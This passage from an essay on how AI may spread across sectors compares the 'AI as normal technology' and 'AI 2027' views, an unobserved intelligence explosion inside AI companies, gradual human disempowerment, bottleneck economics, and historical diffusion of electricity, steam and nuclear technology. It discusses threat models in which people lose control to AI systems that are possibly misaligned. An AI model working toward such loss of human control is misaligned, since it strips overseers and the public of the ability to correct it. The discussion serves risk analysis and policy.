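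The case is most convincing for AI companies. They get new models before anyone else, know best how to use them and face little regulation. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff first wrote code by hand, then copied short snippets from chatbots, and later used agents that could write whole files. In February 2026 the Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* forecast that the "workforce" of each leading AI company, counting AI workers, would grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands.

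The three adopters also affect one another. Narayanan and Kapoor left military AI out of their analysis, and the AI Futures Project objects that no one can dismiss the danger of an arms race without considering the military. The most advanced American AI comes from companies such as OpenAI and Google rather than from traditional arms makers. A government that depends on these companies for its defence may hesitate to restrain them, even if their civilian products give it reason to. Early military adoption could therefore slow the response to failures in other sectors.

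### The silent intelligence explosion

Automated AI research could advance far while hospitals and building sites changed very little. Researchers at an AI company think of ideas, write code, run experiments on the company's computers and train the next model. No patient, planning officer or judge has to approve these steps. If AI could do all of this work, the company could use each model to build a better one without releasing any of the models to the public.

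Automating only some of the steps would have a much smaller effect. Suppose AI did half the work instantly while people did the other half at their usual pace. Research would go only twice as fast, because each project would still wait for the people. Once AI could do the whole job, that limit would disappear. If the first doubling of research speed then took twelve months and each later one took half as long as the one before, all the doublings together would take 12 + 6 + 3 + … months, which never exceeds 24. Shortages of chips or electricity would slow the process at some point. But a great deal could still happen in those two years, while a hospital that began planning a new wing at the start might still be waiting for permission to build it.

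This account doesn't require a sudden jump. The AI Futures Project agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that automation of AI research will increase gradually, but adds that a smooth increase can still be very steep. It also expects superintelligent AI to help with the remaining obstacles, for example by persuading bureaucracies to cut red tape.

Forethought calls the extreme case a "silent intelligence explosion" because the rest of society has barely changed when it begins, whether or not anyone has kept it secret. Governments and other important institutions would have to deal with superintelligence much as they are now, without years of experience with weaker AI agents. Forethought says that people who expect this path should prepare to automate safety research, and perhaps to coordinate a slowdown to lengthen the critical period.

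Forethought thinks this scenario gets too much attention, partly because it is easier to picture than a world that AI has already changed in many ways. Today's systems seem close to being able to transform parts of society, and technologies rarely improve in large jumps, so AI will probably have major effects before an intelligence explosion. Even in the AI Futures Project's scenario, politicians and armed forces are already using AI when research takes off.

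Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that automated research would escape the usual limits. O'Reilly, a technology publisher, quotes Narayanan as saying that even recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves, would not be an exception to slow diffusion. He maintained this position in a keynote at a machine-learning conference in July 2026. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) says that the normal-technology framework is correct and useful unless there is a discontinuity, and that he is not very worried about recursive self-improvement.

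Their main reason is the need for real-world experience, which held back self-driving cars for so long. The AI Futures Project answers that a teenager can learn to drive in a few months. It attributes the slow progress to how much data today's AI needs, and says future systems may need far less. One reader who had taught people to ride motorcycles doubted the comparison. He wrote that learners make the right movements without instruction, perhaps because evolution has already supplied much of the skill.

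Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is stronger for driving or medicine than for AI research. An AI company can test many new ideas on its own computers and get results within hours or days, without putting anyone at risk. Slow feedback could still prevent a better model from curing diseases or running a factory. But alignment becomes critical earlier, when AI research is automated and the new models are still inside the company.

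### What both camps agreed on in November 2025

Narayanan and Kapoor observed in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that two contradictory worldviews can each seem self-evident to the people who hold them. In July 2025, members of both camps met at a two-day workshop, looked for strong disagreements about the near future, and were surprised to find none. Narayanan and Kapoor then wrote a joint statement with Kokotajlo and two of his co-authors, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, from a first draft by the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini. Asterisk published it that November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

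The agreement depends on the term "strong AGI", which the statement defines as AI that can learn, adapt, work independently and coordinate at least as well as top humans. Such systems could do virtually everything people can, but faster and more cheaply. Both camps agreed that AI would be a normal technology until strong AGI arrived. Industries would hand over tasks gradually as they came to trust AI and reorganized their work to use it. If AI automated one part of AI research, another part would become the bottleneck, and overall progress would speed up only moderately. The *AI 2027* camp added in a note that AI might stop being normal somewhat before strong AGI, particularly if the last stages took a long time.

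Both camps also agreed that strong AGI would not be normal if someone built and deployed it within the next decade. They thought it would probably not arrive before 2029. None of them would be very surprised if AI still could not reliably book a flight by the end of 2029, even though it might match human experts on most existing benchmarks much sooner. At the time, Kokotajlo's median forecast for strong AGI was 2030, Larsen's was 2033 and Lifland's was 2035.

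The policy section of the Asterisk statement starts from the view that alignment is unsolved and people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. It therefore says that current AI must not have autonomous control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons, data centres or government decision-making. It supports independent audits, whistleblower protection and more technical expertise in government. It also describes the spread of AI through the economy as generally good, partly because this helps people learn about AI's strengths and weaknesses.

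The AI Futures Project agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about what people should do with critical systems, but they differ on how organisations will act. The AI Futures Project expects governments, armies and AI companies to be under strong pressure to hand over control to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor are more confident that organisations will wait for proof that AI is reliable, though they don't make this claim about the military.

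The two camps still disagree about what happens once AI research is fully automated. *AI 2027* expects this to speed up progress dramatically, and considered it more likely than not within a decade. Narayanan and Kapoor do not think anyone can build strong AGI in a laboratory. They believe it would take a long process of use and correction in the real world, and they expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. The camps also disagree about how to keep very capable AI safe. *AI 2027* treats solving alignment as essential because it expects outside controls to work on weaker systems but fail as AI becomes more superhuman. Narayanan and Kapoor consider solving alignment helpful but rely more on other controls.

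If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about how strong AGI develops, many of its failures will happen in public, where customers and regulators can see them. If *AI 2027* is right, the employees of one company might be the only people to see the most important warnings. Both camps agree that rapid progress in secret would be dangerous and potentially catastrophic, and want AI companies to tell the public promptly about new capabilities, safety incidents and the methods they use to control their models.

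## The view that the order of sectors matters more than the speed

Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with the AI Futures Project mainly about how fast AI will change society. Other writers care more about which uses come first. Some think people can choose a safer order, for example by using AI to help governments negotiate before using it to design better AI. Others warn that uneven arrival can itself do harm, because sectors that AI has already changed put pressure on those that people still run.

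### Several transitions

In early 2023 the ACS research group at Charles University in Prague argued in *Cyborg Periods* that there would be many AI transitions, at different times in different domains. A domain is a kind of work, such as trading or military strategy, and can be narrower than a sector. Each domain may go through three periods. In the human period, people clearly outperform AI, which is at most a little helpful. In the "cyborg" period, people and AI have different strengths, so a team of both outperforms either alone. In the AI period, people contribute almost nothing and may make the results worse.

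Chess and Go had passed through all three periods by 2023. At that time the group placed visual art, programming and trading in the mixed period, and alignment research and high-level management decisions in the human period. It thought some domains might never reach the AI period, while others might pass through the mixed period very quickly or skip it.

The group expects people to do their most important work on reducing risk during the mixed periods. Teams of people and AI will be more powerful than people alone, will have a better idea of what very advanced AI looks like, and will probably make the key decisions about deploying it. Once AI is clearly more powerful than people, it may be too late to change course. The group admits that these teams could also widen inequality or speed up dangerous projects.

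The group suggests two safer orders. One is to automate coordination, meaning reaching and keeping agreements, before automating the domains that give AI power. Rival companies and governments could then use fairly narrow AI systems to bargain over how much power to give more advanced ones, and a coalition might become strong enough to enforce those limits. The other is to automate alignment research faster than AI research, so that safety methods improve sooner than AI itself.

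Either order could increase the lead time. In the earlier example, a failure in 2026, a four-year response and a critical use in 2028 give a lead time of −2 years. If automated alignment research cut the response to one year, the lead time would be 1 year (2028 − 2026 − 1). If an agreement instead postponed the critical use to 2031, the lead time would also be 1 year (2031 − 2026 − 4).

However, alignment research is hard to automate separately from other AI research. Much of it is writing code, running experiments on models and interpreting the results, so an AI that could do it could probably do a lot of ordinary AI research too. An AI company could still give alignment a larger share of its computing power, but it would have to keep doing so while its competitors did not.

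Coordination is easier to separate from AI research, but an AI that is good at helping people agree may also be good at manipulating them. The ACS group lists persuasion among the domains where automation could greatly increase power. In one of its sketches, cultural change and AI research speed up before anything else. The public might then demand that governments regulate or nationalise the AI companies, or people might adopt a new ideology in which handing power to AI is virtuous. The group doubts that anyone can predict the order, so it wants people to become very good at correcting course.

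### Changes that could prepare society

In December 2025, Forethought contrasted the silent intelligence explosion with two paths in which AI changes society substantially before AI research takes off.

On the "turbocharged economy" path, AI agents carry out increasingly ambitious tasks and drive growth in many sectors. Research of all kinds speeds up but still needs people. By the time AI matches people's general abilities, society has had practice with AI agents and other new technologies, and AI is a much bigger political issue. This could leave society richer, less corrupt and more willing to invest in safety. But it could also produce a growing class of unemployed people, small elites that make key decisions in private, and new technologies that trigger wars. To make the better outcome more likely, Forethought recommends building legal and technical rules for AI agents and preventing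 any one group from becoming too powerful.

On the "epistemics first" path, AI first changes how people find information, make decisions and coordinate. It works mostly in the background of platforms people already use. Leaders with the right tools would understand their situation far better than anyone can today, and could avoid major blunders. But the same tools could mislead everyone who relies on them. Forethought therefore wants to find ways to measure which tools are trustworthy, and then encourage people to adopt those.

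A tool of this kind can be useful without many direct users. Forethought's *Which type of transformative AI will come first?*, a newsletter version of the argument, compares automated forecasts to satellite data, which few people look at but which improves the weather forecasts everyone uses. The technology is already well advanced, since AI had caught up with the best human forecasters by late 2026.

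Forethought also argues that people today have more leverage over early changes than over later ones. Only people alive before the first transformation can prepare for it, whereas later researchers can work on what follows. There will probably be more researchers by then, because interest in AI is growing, and AI systems may eventually do most of the planning. Early changes are also easier to predict. Forethought acknowledges that the earliest changes tend to be small, and that some later ones need preparation now.

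This argument is weakest if AI companies automate their research before AI changes much else. Better tools for forecasting and negotiation would then help only if the companies and their governments already had them and used them.

### Who could change the order?

Forethought proposes speeding up some uses of AI and slowing others, by funding one technology over another and by promoting or discouraging adoption. It particularly favours speeding up uses that contribute little to superintelligence, so that they arrive before an intelligence explosion.

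Speeding up one use of AI is easier than slowing another down. A single foundation can pay for a negotiation tool even if nobody else cooperates. Delaying automated AI research would require every leading developer to hold back, although each has strong commercial reasons to go first. A government can restrain the companies in its own country, but it still has to worry about companies elsewhere.

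No developer may keep a large enough lead to set the order alone. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, compare a company whose spending on training grows about 3.6-fold a year with a small developer that always spends $1,000. Both get 1.4 times as much computing per dollar each year from better hardware, and better algorithms make that computing 2.8 times as effective. A standard formula then gives each model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text:

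loss = 1070 × C^−0.155 + 1.7

C is the amount of computing used in training. The loss can't fall below 1.7, however much computing is used. Ten times as much computing removes only about 30% of the loss above 1.7, so each further increase in spending lowers the loss by less. With these numbers, the rich company's advantage peaks a little over three years after the two budgets were equal, then shrinks towards zero.

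If this is right, a company that refused to automate AI research would delay its automation but could not prevent it. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that the model is less reliable for systems that learn by trial and error or from data they generate themselves. Their data show models that are cheap to run catching up with the best ones, but the evidence on models with small training budgets is inconclusive.

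Choosing the order also requires knowing where each technology will lead. Forethought quotes a 1991 paper about hypertext, the linked text on which the World Wide Web is built. Even its optimistic author thought hypertext would have difficulty reaching as many readers as serious books. A funder who speeds up a supposedly harmless tool could similarly misjudge where it will lead.

Funders and governments can therefore change when some uses of AI arrive, mainly by bringing helpful ones forward. No single actor seems able to hold back the most dangerous uses, and the ACS group's first strategy is meant to solve this problem by improving coordination early.

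### How people could lose control without an accident

Jan Kulveit, who supplied most of the ideas in *Cyborg Periods*, later co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which makes the main argument that AI can do lasting harm by gradually taking over society's work. The paper argues that people could permanently lose control of society even if no AI ever tried to seize it.

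Economies, governments and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Kulveit and his co-authors think it may matter more that these systems cannot run without people, though this is less visible. About 60% of American GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, so companies depend on people both as workers and as customers. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. Ideas need people to spread them, so beliefs that ruined the communities that held them tended to disappear. If AI takes over these roles, each system can keep running without serving people.

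Countries that depend on oil revenue are a partial precedent. Their governments need little tax from ordinary citizens and can use the oil money to keep the loyalty of elites and the army. A government that depended on taxes from AI companies might have just as little reason to listen to its citizens.

Each step towards this outcome can look sensible to the person who takes it. A manager lets AI choose suppliers because competitors already do. A student avoids a profession that AI may soon take over, which leaves fewer people able to do the work. An official has AI draft a regulation because it is quicker. Meanwhile the economy grows and public services may improve. In the milder version, people stay rich but control a shrinking share of economic activity. In the worse version, AI systems outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials until many cannot afford necessities.

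The AI systems in this scenario can all do what their owners intend, so regulators may have no malfunction to investigate. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes that early failures will serve as warnings. The warning (T_warning) might come very late or not at all, and a long delay between sectors would then be of little use.

Kulveit and his co-authors expect the economy, culture and the state to drift away from human interests at different rates, and they do not expect the slower ones to hold back the faster ones. A company that has replaced most of its staff with AI can spend its profits on lobbying for weaker rules and on advertising that makes AI more acceptable. Using one system to repair another can also backfire. If AI takes most jobs and the state supports everyone by taxing AI companies, citizens keep their incomes but come to depend on a state that no longer needs their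 taxes.

This kind of harm could begin during the mixed period, which the ACS group considers the best time to act. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, predicts that workers will compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI alone. If these mixed teams win on efficiency but their work reflects human values less well, people could lose influence while every team still has a human member.

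### The bottleneck formula

A simple formula shows why sectors that people still run would come under growing pressure. Suppose the economy needs two kinds of work, and neither can fully make up for a shortage of the other:

Y = (0.5/X1 + 0.5/X2)^−1

In the formula Y = (0.5/X1 + 0.5/X2)^−1, Y is total output, X1 is the amount of work done in a sector that AI has automated, such as software, and X2 is the amount done in a sector that people still run, such as construction. Both X1 and X2 start at 1, so Y is also 1. If X1 grows without limit while X2 stays at 1, the first fraction approaches 0 and Y approaches (0.5/1)^−1 = 2. Even unlimited software only doubles total output, because output also depends on construction, which has not grown.

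As X1 grows, the reward for speeding up the slow sector grows too:

| X1 | Output if X2 = 1 | Output if X2 = 2 | Gain from doubling X2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.33 | 33% |
| 10 | 1.82 | 3.33 | 83% |
| 100 | 1.98 | 3.92 | 98% |
| No limit | 2.00 | 4.00 | 100% |

By contrast, doubling X1 from 100 to 200 would raise output by only about 0.5%. An investor who wanted to increase output further would invest in construction instead of software.

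The builders might do very well for a time. If each sector earns what its work adds at the margin, the slow sector's share of income rises from half to nearly all as X1 grows. High pay gives people in that sector little reason to worry, but it gives everyone else a strong reason to automate that sector's work. In a simplified projection by Kulveit and colleagues, wages grow at first and then collapse before automation is complete.

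The formula is a special case of the model of a whole economy of tasks in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), which calls the scarcest tasks "weak links". The paper estimates that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, while machines kept improving at the tasks they already did, 87% of productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. Businesses therefore have a long record of responding to this kind of reward by extending machines to more tasks.

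Public institutions may face a similar pressure. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how officials could come to see human deliberation as an expensive delay and hand more decisions to AI. People would then lose the skills they need to challenge those decisions or take them back. This sequence is a hypothesis, and a strong incentive to automate does not guarantee that anyone can or will. Machines may still be unable to do the work, and voters may want human judges even if they are slow.

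### Slow sectors as brakes

The same formula supports a more hopeful view. As long as some sectors are hard to automate, they limit how fast the economy can change. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern of automation. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth becomes explosive, but not until around 2060, when machines take over the last weak links.

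In another calculation by Jones, GDP would rise by 19% if AI replaced all cognitive labour and so supplied half of the economy's inputs, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026). This ceiling is far lower than the doubling in the two-sector formula because the result depends on how easily one kind of work can make up for another. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026) summarises a discussion in which the economists suggest that weak links may give humanity time to deal with inequality, politics and existential risk.

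But although these sectors slow the growth of total output, a dangerous use of AI may not need much output. Jones (2026) warns in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links may speed up the risks even as they slow the benefits. Someone with an AI superhuman at software engineering could do great damage by hacking the financial system or a virology laboratory. In the formula, if X1 is unlimited and an attack cuts X2 from 1 to 0.1, output falls from 2 to 0.2, and no progress in the automated sector can make up the loss.

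A bottleneck in AI research would do more for safety than one in construction. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists several possible bottlenecks, including research tasks that AI cannot do, a shortage of computing power for experiments and a lack of good data. How much any of them would slow progress depends on whether better AI can compensate for it.

### Would people resist?

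People could use politics to protect the sectors they still run. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, argues that humans will keep the power to vote. They could ban AI from critical sectors, or allow AI-run businesses to grow only if they had a good safety record.

Kulveit and his co-authors have less faith in elections. They think voting could continue while politicians relied on AI to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws meant. Restrictions on AI would also be costly, so companies would try to evade them, and countries that kept them might lose power to countries that did not. They therefore see such limits mostly as stopgaps, but still think people can intervene. They propose, among other things, tracking AI's share of GDP and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes. These figures could warn people of a gradual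 change they might otherwise miss.

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences disputes the picture of a smooth decline. He argues that gradual scenarios include the feedback that makes matters worse but leave out the feedback that would check it, and that they treat people as onlookers. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 American screenwriters went on strike, partly to win rules on the use of AI. Many of the workers AI threatens today are highly skilled and may be better able to organise. Jedlička imagines open conflict between people whose living depends on AI and people who have lost work or independence because of it.

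He also expects AI to spread at different speeds in different countries. The European Union has stricter rules and stronger worker protections than the United States, and the Chinese government can control both deployment and public debate. He therefore doubts that people everywhere would lose power in the same way. Kulveit and his co-authors are more pessimistic about such differences, because the countries that handed the most over to AI might become the strongest.

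Jedlička's main idea is a "social singularity", his term for a sudden change in society that people cause because they expect very powerful AI, whether or not it has arrived. If enough people act on that expectation, they could redirect or stop AI development. A frightening forecast could then lead people to prevent the outcome it describes, without waiting for a failure first.

Jedlička's criticism is partly unfair. *Gradual Disempowerment* discusses strikes, boycotts and revolution, but predicts that AI will make all of them less effective. His stronger point is that people may start fighting back long before AI has that effect. He does not show that they would win, and he acknowledges that the machine-breakers usually had little lasting effect. A failed revolt can also strengthen the existing order. He also accepts that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest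 interrupted them.

Whether people can resist successfully may depend on the order in which AI takes over different kinds of work. If it replaces office workers while the state still needs human police, soldiers and taxpayers, the people who lose their jobs will have allies the government cannot ignore. If governments automate surveillance and policing first, protest will be much harder by the time most people have a reason to join it.

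## What earlier technologies show, and whether it applies to AI

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI will take decades to change the economy, and they cite the electrification of factories as a precedent. American manufacturers probably first drove machines with electric motors in 1883, the year after Thomas Edison began selling power, but the large gains in factory output came only in the 1920s. The economic historian Paul David drew attention to this delay in a 1990 paper comparing the dynamo, or electric generator, with the computer. Economists were puzzled that computers had done so little for productivity, and David pointed out that factories had been at a similar stage with electricity in 1900.

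### Why new motors changed little at first

Devine, in *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*, compiled the share of factory machine power that came from electric motors, alongside two measures of productivity:

| Year | Electric share of machine power | Output per hour worked (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | under 1% | 126.8 | 77.5 |
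| 1899 | 5% | 146.2 | 69.9 |
| 1909 | 25% | 166.5 | 59.4 |
| 1919 | 53% | 186.6 | 48.9 |
| 1929 | 78% | 321.5 | 74.5 |

A logistic curve through electricity's shares of machine power in 1899 and 1929 has a speed, k, of about 0.14 per year, so the share takes about 31 years to rise from 10% to 90%. The productivity gains came even later than the motors. Between 1899 and 1919, electricity went from a twentieth of machine power to more than half, but output per hour rose by only 28%, compared with 72% over the next ten years.

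Before electricity, one steam engine or water wheel usually powered a whole factory. It turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling, and belts carried the motion down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The whole network turned all day, even if only a few machines were in use, and if the engine broke down, everything stopped. When factory owners first bought electric motors, they replaced the engine but kept the shafts and belts (Devine, 1983, *From Shafts to Wires*). In some textile mills, one large motor drove more than a thousand looms.

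This saved very little money. Fuel or electricity for the machines usually made up 0.5% to 3% of the cost of making a product. Even a later, better arrangement, with a separate motor for each group of machines, typically cut coal use by only 20% to 25%. At the top of both ranges, the saving is 25% of 3%, or less than 1% of the cost of making the product.

Printers, clothing makers and textile mills adopted electric motors first because they needed cleanliness, a steady speed and easy control. In 1889 printers and publishers owned more than a quarter of the electric motor capacity in manufacturing. Electricity also suited firms that needed only a little power, while owners of large, efficient steam engines had the least reason to switch. A small steam engine burned 7 to 10 pounds of coal to do work that took a large one as little as 1.5 pounds, but small electric motors were nearly as efficient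 as large ones.

### Rebuilding the factory

The large gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor, an arrangement called unit drive. They could then place machines in the order of the work, so materials no longer travelled back and forth across the building. With no shafts overhead, cranes could move loads anywhere, and roofs could be lighter. The US Government Printing Office added forty presses without enlarging its building. In 1901 an engineering professor summarised reports that factories often produced 20% to 30% more with the same space, machines and workers. Some enthusiasts for electric drive sold electrical equipment, so the figures may be too high, but they are many times larger than the saving on coal.

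Unit drive required more motor capacity as well as a new layout. Because each motor had to handle its own machine's heaviest load, the motors together often needed five to seven times the capacity of one motor driving the whole group. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, attribute the delay mainly to old factories that still worked well enough that replacing them was unprofitable. Power from central stations also became much cheaper only after about 1914, and the investment boom of the 1920s then gave firms a chance to build new plants. David's 1990 paper noted that expanding industries, such as tobacco, fabricated metals and transport equipment, had built electric plants earlier because they needed new factories anyway. A shoe factory in Maine, by contrast, was still using line shafts in 1962.

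Industries adopted motors at different times, but many gained from them in the same decade. David and Wright measured total factor productivity, which is output relative to the labour and capital used to produce it. In manufacturing, it grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth accelerated in 13 of manufacturing's 14 main industry groups. Sectors differed much more. Over the decade, total factor productivity rose by 76% in manufacturing, 41% in mining and only 14% on farms.

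Electricity was only one cause of the acceleration in manufacturing productivity growth in the 1920s. Relative to other prices, factory wages after 1920 were 50% to 70% higher than ten years earlier, largely because mass immigration from Europe had ended. This gave employers a strong reason to use workers better, and Ford's assembly line showed them one way to do it. *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* (Crafts, 2001) cites an estimate from earlier work by David and Wright that unit drive contributed 2.4 percentage points to annual manufacturing productivity growth during the decade, about half of the acceleration. The gains may have needed both the new technology and the change in the labour market, so it is risky to treat the forty-year delay as a property of electricity itself.

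### Steam, tractors and computers

Steam took even longer, for a different reason. James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769, but steam did not match water as a source of power in Britain until 1830, according to *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003). In 1870 mining and cotton textiles still used almost half of all steam power, while farming and most services had hardly adopted it. Early engines burned too much coal for most businesses. A mid-nineteenth-century high-pressure engine did the same work as Watt's with 5 pounds of coal instead of 12.5, but it needed stronger boilers and a better understanding of heat. Crafts estimates that steam's main effect on productivity came after about 80 years, twice as long as for electricity.

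Railways spread much faster. The first major line opened in 1830, and by 1855 the capital invested in British railways equalled 30% of a year's GDP. Railway companies were building a new system around the steam engine, while most mill owners already had a working source of power.

Tractors spread slowly on American farms. Fewer than one farm in twenty had one in 1920, and fewer than one in four in 1940. Early tractors could plough wheat fields but could not easily weed between rows of corn or cotton, so they were worth more in some regions than others. The economists Rodolfo Manuelli and Ananth Seshadri have argued that farmers waited because tractors kept improving and cheap labour during the Depression made horses and hired hands a sensible choice for longer, not because farmers were irrational or slow to learn. On this explanation, adoption was slow because of price and quality, and a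 technology that improves quickly could spread quickly.

Computers raised growth sooner than steam or electricity had. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". Crafts later used the same growth accounting method to compare computers and communications equipment with the two older technologies. Computing and communications contributed about 0.7 percentage points a year to American growth from 1974 to the mid-1990s, and more than twice that in the late 1990s. Steam never contributed as much in Britain, and electricity contributed only about half as much before the 1920s. Crafts concluded that the real puzzle was why economists had expected more from computers so soon. His comparison somewhat favors computers, because statisticians adjusted their prices for improving quality but didn't do the same for steam engines.

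Official figures can also miss the early stages of a technology, a pattern that Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call the "productivity J-curve". Suppose a firm has 100 workers and an output of 100. It moves ten workers from production to redesigning its work around a new computer system, and output falls to 90. The redesign is valuable, but the firm doesn't sell it, so the statistics show a 10% fall in productivity. If the new system later lets the 100 workers produce 120, the statistics show a rapid gain but leave out the earlier investment that made it possible. The three economists estimated that, after correcting for such investments, American productivity at the end of 2017 was about 16% higher than official measures showed.

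The J-curve is another reason for governments not to wait for economic data before responding to AI, because productivity might look weak for years while firms prepare to use AI on a large scale.

### How long countries waited

Electricity and steam are only two cases. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2008) looked for a general pattern across 15 technologies in 166 countries between 1820 and 2003. The technologies included steamships, railways, cars, electricity, medical scanners and the internet. They wanted to measure the adoption lag, the time between a technology's invention and its adoption in each country.

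Records rarely show when a country first used a technology, so Comin and Hobijn inferred the date from the shape of later growth. In their model, use climbs steeply at first and then more gently, so the more sharply a country's curve is still bending, the more recently the country probably started. Because the method relies on the bend rather than the amount of use, it doesn't mistake a poor country with few ships for a late adopter. For steam and motor ships, it gives adoption dates of 1813 for the United States, 1868 for Argentina, 1901 for Japan and 1959 for Nigeria.

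Comin and Hobijn had enough data for 1,278 country-technology pairs, and 836 of these gave plausible and precise estimates. The average adoption lag was 47 years and the median was 35. Their published 2010 version gives an average of 45 years. *How do new technologies diffuse*, a later working paper from the World Intellectual Property Organization, finds 41 years for 31 technologies in 139 countries.

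The lag between a technology's invention and its adoption has shortened considerably over time, which averages hide. Half the countries in the 2008 study took about a century to adopt steamships and railways, but less than 15 years to adopt personal computers and the internet. On average, the lag was 4.3 years shorter for each decade later that a technology was invented. The trend was almost the same before and after 1950, so it began well before digital technology. It can't continue indefinitely, because a technology invented forty years after the personal computer would have a lag about 17 years shorter, which would put its adoption before its invention.

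The way the study chose its data may exaggerate the trend. Comin and Hobijn required more than ten years of observations for each country and technology, and their data ended in 2003. The sample therefore excluded any country that first used the internet in 2000, but it could include one that adopted the railway very late. Still, older technologies, which this problem should affect much less, show the same acceleration.

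A short lag also doesn't mean that a country uses a technology widely. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2013) found that poor countries have been catching up with rich ones in how soon they adopt new technologies but falling behind in how much they use them. *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* (Comin, Hobijn and Rovito) found that the familiar S-shaped curve stops fitting once researchers count the amount of use and not just the number of users. Sectors may differ in the same way. Two industries could both adopt AI in 2025, and one could still be using it only for minor tasks ten years later.

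### Did dangerous uses come last?

Researchers who study diffusion usually measure ordinary use, such as factory horsepower or the tonnage of merchant ships, and seldom ask whether dangerous uses come before or after harmless ones. None of the 15 technologies Comin and Hobijn studied is a weapon, so the average adoption lag they found, about 45 years, doesn't indicate when armed forces will use a technology.

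With nuclear technology, the most dangerous use came first. The United States tested an atomic bomb in July 1945 and dropped two on Japan that August. An experimental reactor in Idaho first generated electricity in 1951, enough to light four bulbs, and a Soviet reactor began supplying a power grid in 1954. The bomb did not have to be cheap or popular, because one government wanted it urgently, paid for it in secret and needed only a few to work. Military needs also influenced civilian technology. Calder Hall, the British power station that opened in 1956, made plutonium for weapons as well as electricity, and the reactor at America's first full-scale civilian nuclear plant grew out of the Navy's work on submarines.

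Aviation is a more mixed case. The Wright brothers flew in 1903, the US Army bought one of their aeroplanes in 1909, and an Italian pilot dropped bombs by hand on Ottoman forces in Libya in 1911. The first scheduled passenger service by aeroplane opened in Florida in 1914 and lasted only a few months. Airlines grew after the First World War, often with surplus military aircraft. But the early bombs did little damage, and aeroplanes did not destroy whole cities until the 1940s, when airlines had been flying for about two decades. In those years, people learned from crashes how to build more reliable aircraft, which also made bombers more effective.

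Electricity in the home comes closest to the order that Narayanan and Kapoor expect for AI. Overhead wires killed workers and passers-by in American cities in the 1880s, and faulty wiring caused fires. Insurers paid for the fires, so they had good reason to press for better wiring. The first national electrical code appeared in 1897, when very few American homes had electricity, and by 1930 about two thirds did. Each accident harmed a few people at most, investigators could often find the cause, and the same fault was likely to occur in other houses.

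These cases suggest that danger alone does not make a use arrive last. Danger delays adoption when the people at risk can refuse the technology, or when the adopter has to pay for the damage. It delays adoption much less when the harm falls on an enemy, and in a war it may even speed adoption up. Three well-known examples cannot show how often dangerous uses come before or after safer ones. They are also evidence only about when AI might reach dangerous uses, not about how it would behave there, because none of these technologies had aims of its own.

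Even when dangerous uses come early, a minor use can sometimes provide a safety lesson in time. In the 1910s and 1920s, American factory workers painted watch dials with radium, and many shaped their brushes with their lips. By 1925 doctors had linked radium to illness and deaths among them. In 1941, 16 years later, the US government published a limit on how much radium a worker's body could safely contain, and scientists on the atomic bomb project later used it to set limits for plutonium. If large-scale plutonium production in 1944 counts as the critical use, the lead time was 1944 − 1925 − 16 = 3 years. The lesson helped protect the people who made the bomb, but it did nothing to protect the people the bomb would kill.

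### How far AI resembles electricity

The closest parallel is the need to reorganise work. A company that gives its staff a chatbot but keeps every meeting, form and approval is much like a mill that replaced its steam engine but kept the shafts. If drafting takes 5% of the time to settle an insurance claim, instant drafting saves at most 5% of that time. For larger gains, managers have to change who decides what and find out how the work is really done, because much of it has never been written down.

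AI also requires complementary investments. Firms have to clean up their data, train people and build ways to check the AI's work, just as factory owners had to buy more motors and put up new buildings. Liability may be a bigger obstacle for AI than it was for electric motors. Many factory owners paid less for fire insurance after they installed motors, because they no longer needed holes in the floors for belts, and fire could spread through those holes. A hospital that uses AI to choose treatments is still responsible for mistakes, and it may not be able to show an insurer in advance that AI will reduce them.

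Most of the differences favour faster adoption of AI. Factories had to wait decades for cheap power from central stations, whereas AI reaches users over the internet, on computers and phones they already own. AI still needs data centres, but customers don't have to build them. A bookkeeper can try AI in an afternoon, and the firm loses very little if it is useless. Much of the delay in electrification came from buildings that were too valuable to abandon. Offices have less of this problem, although old software can be nearly as hard to replace as an old factory. Generative AI has already spread among American adults faster than personal computers did.

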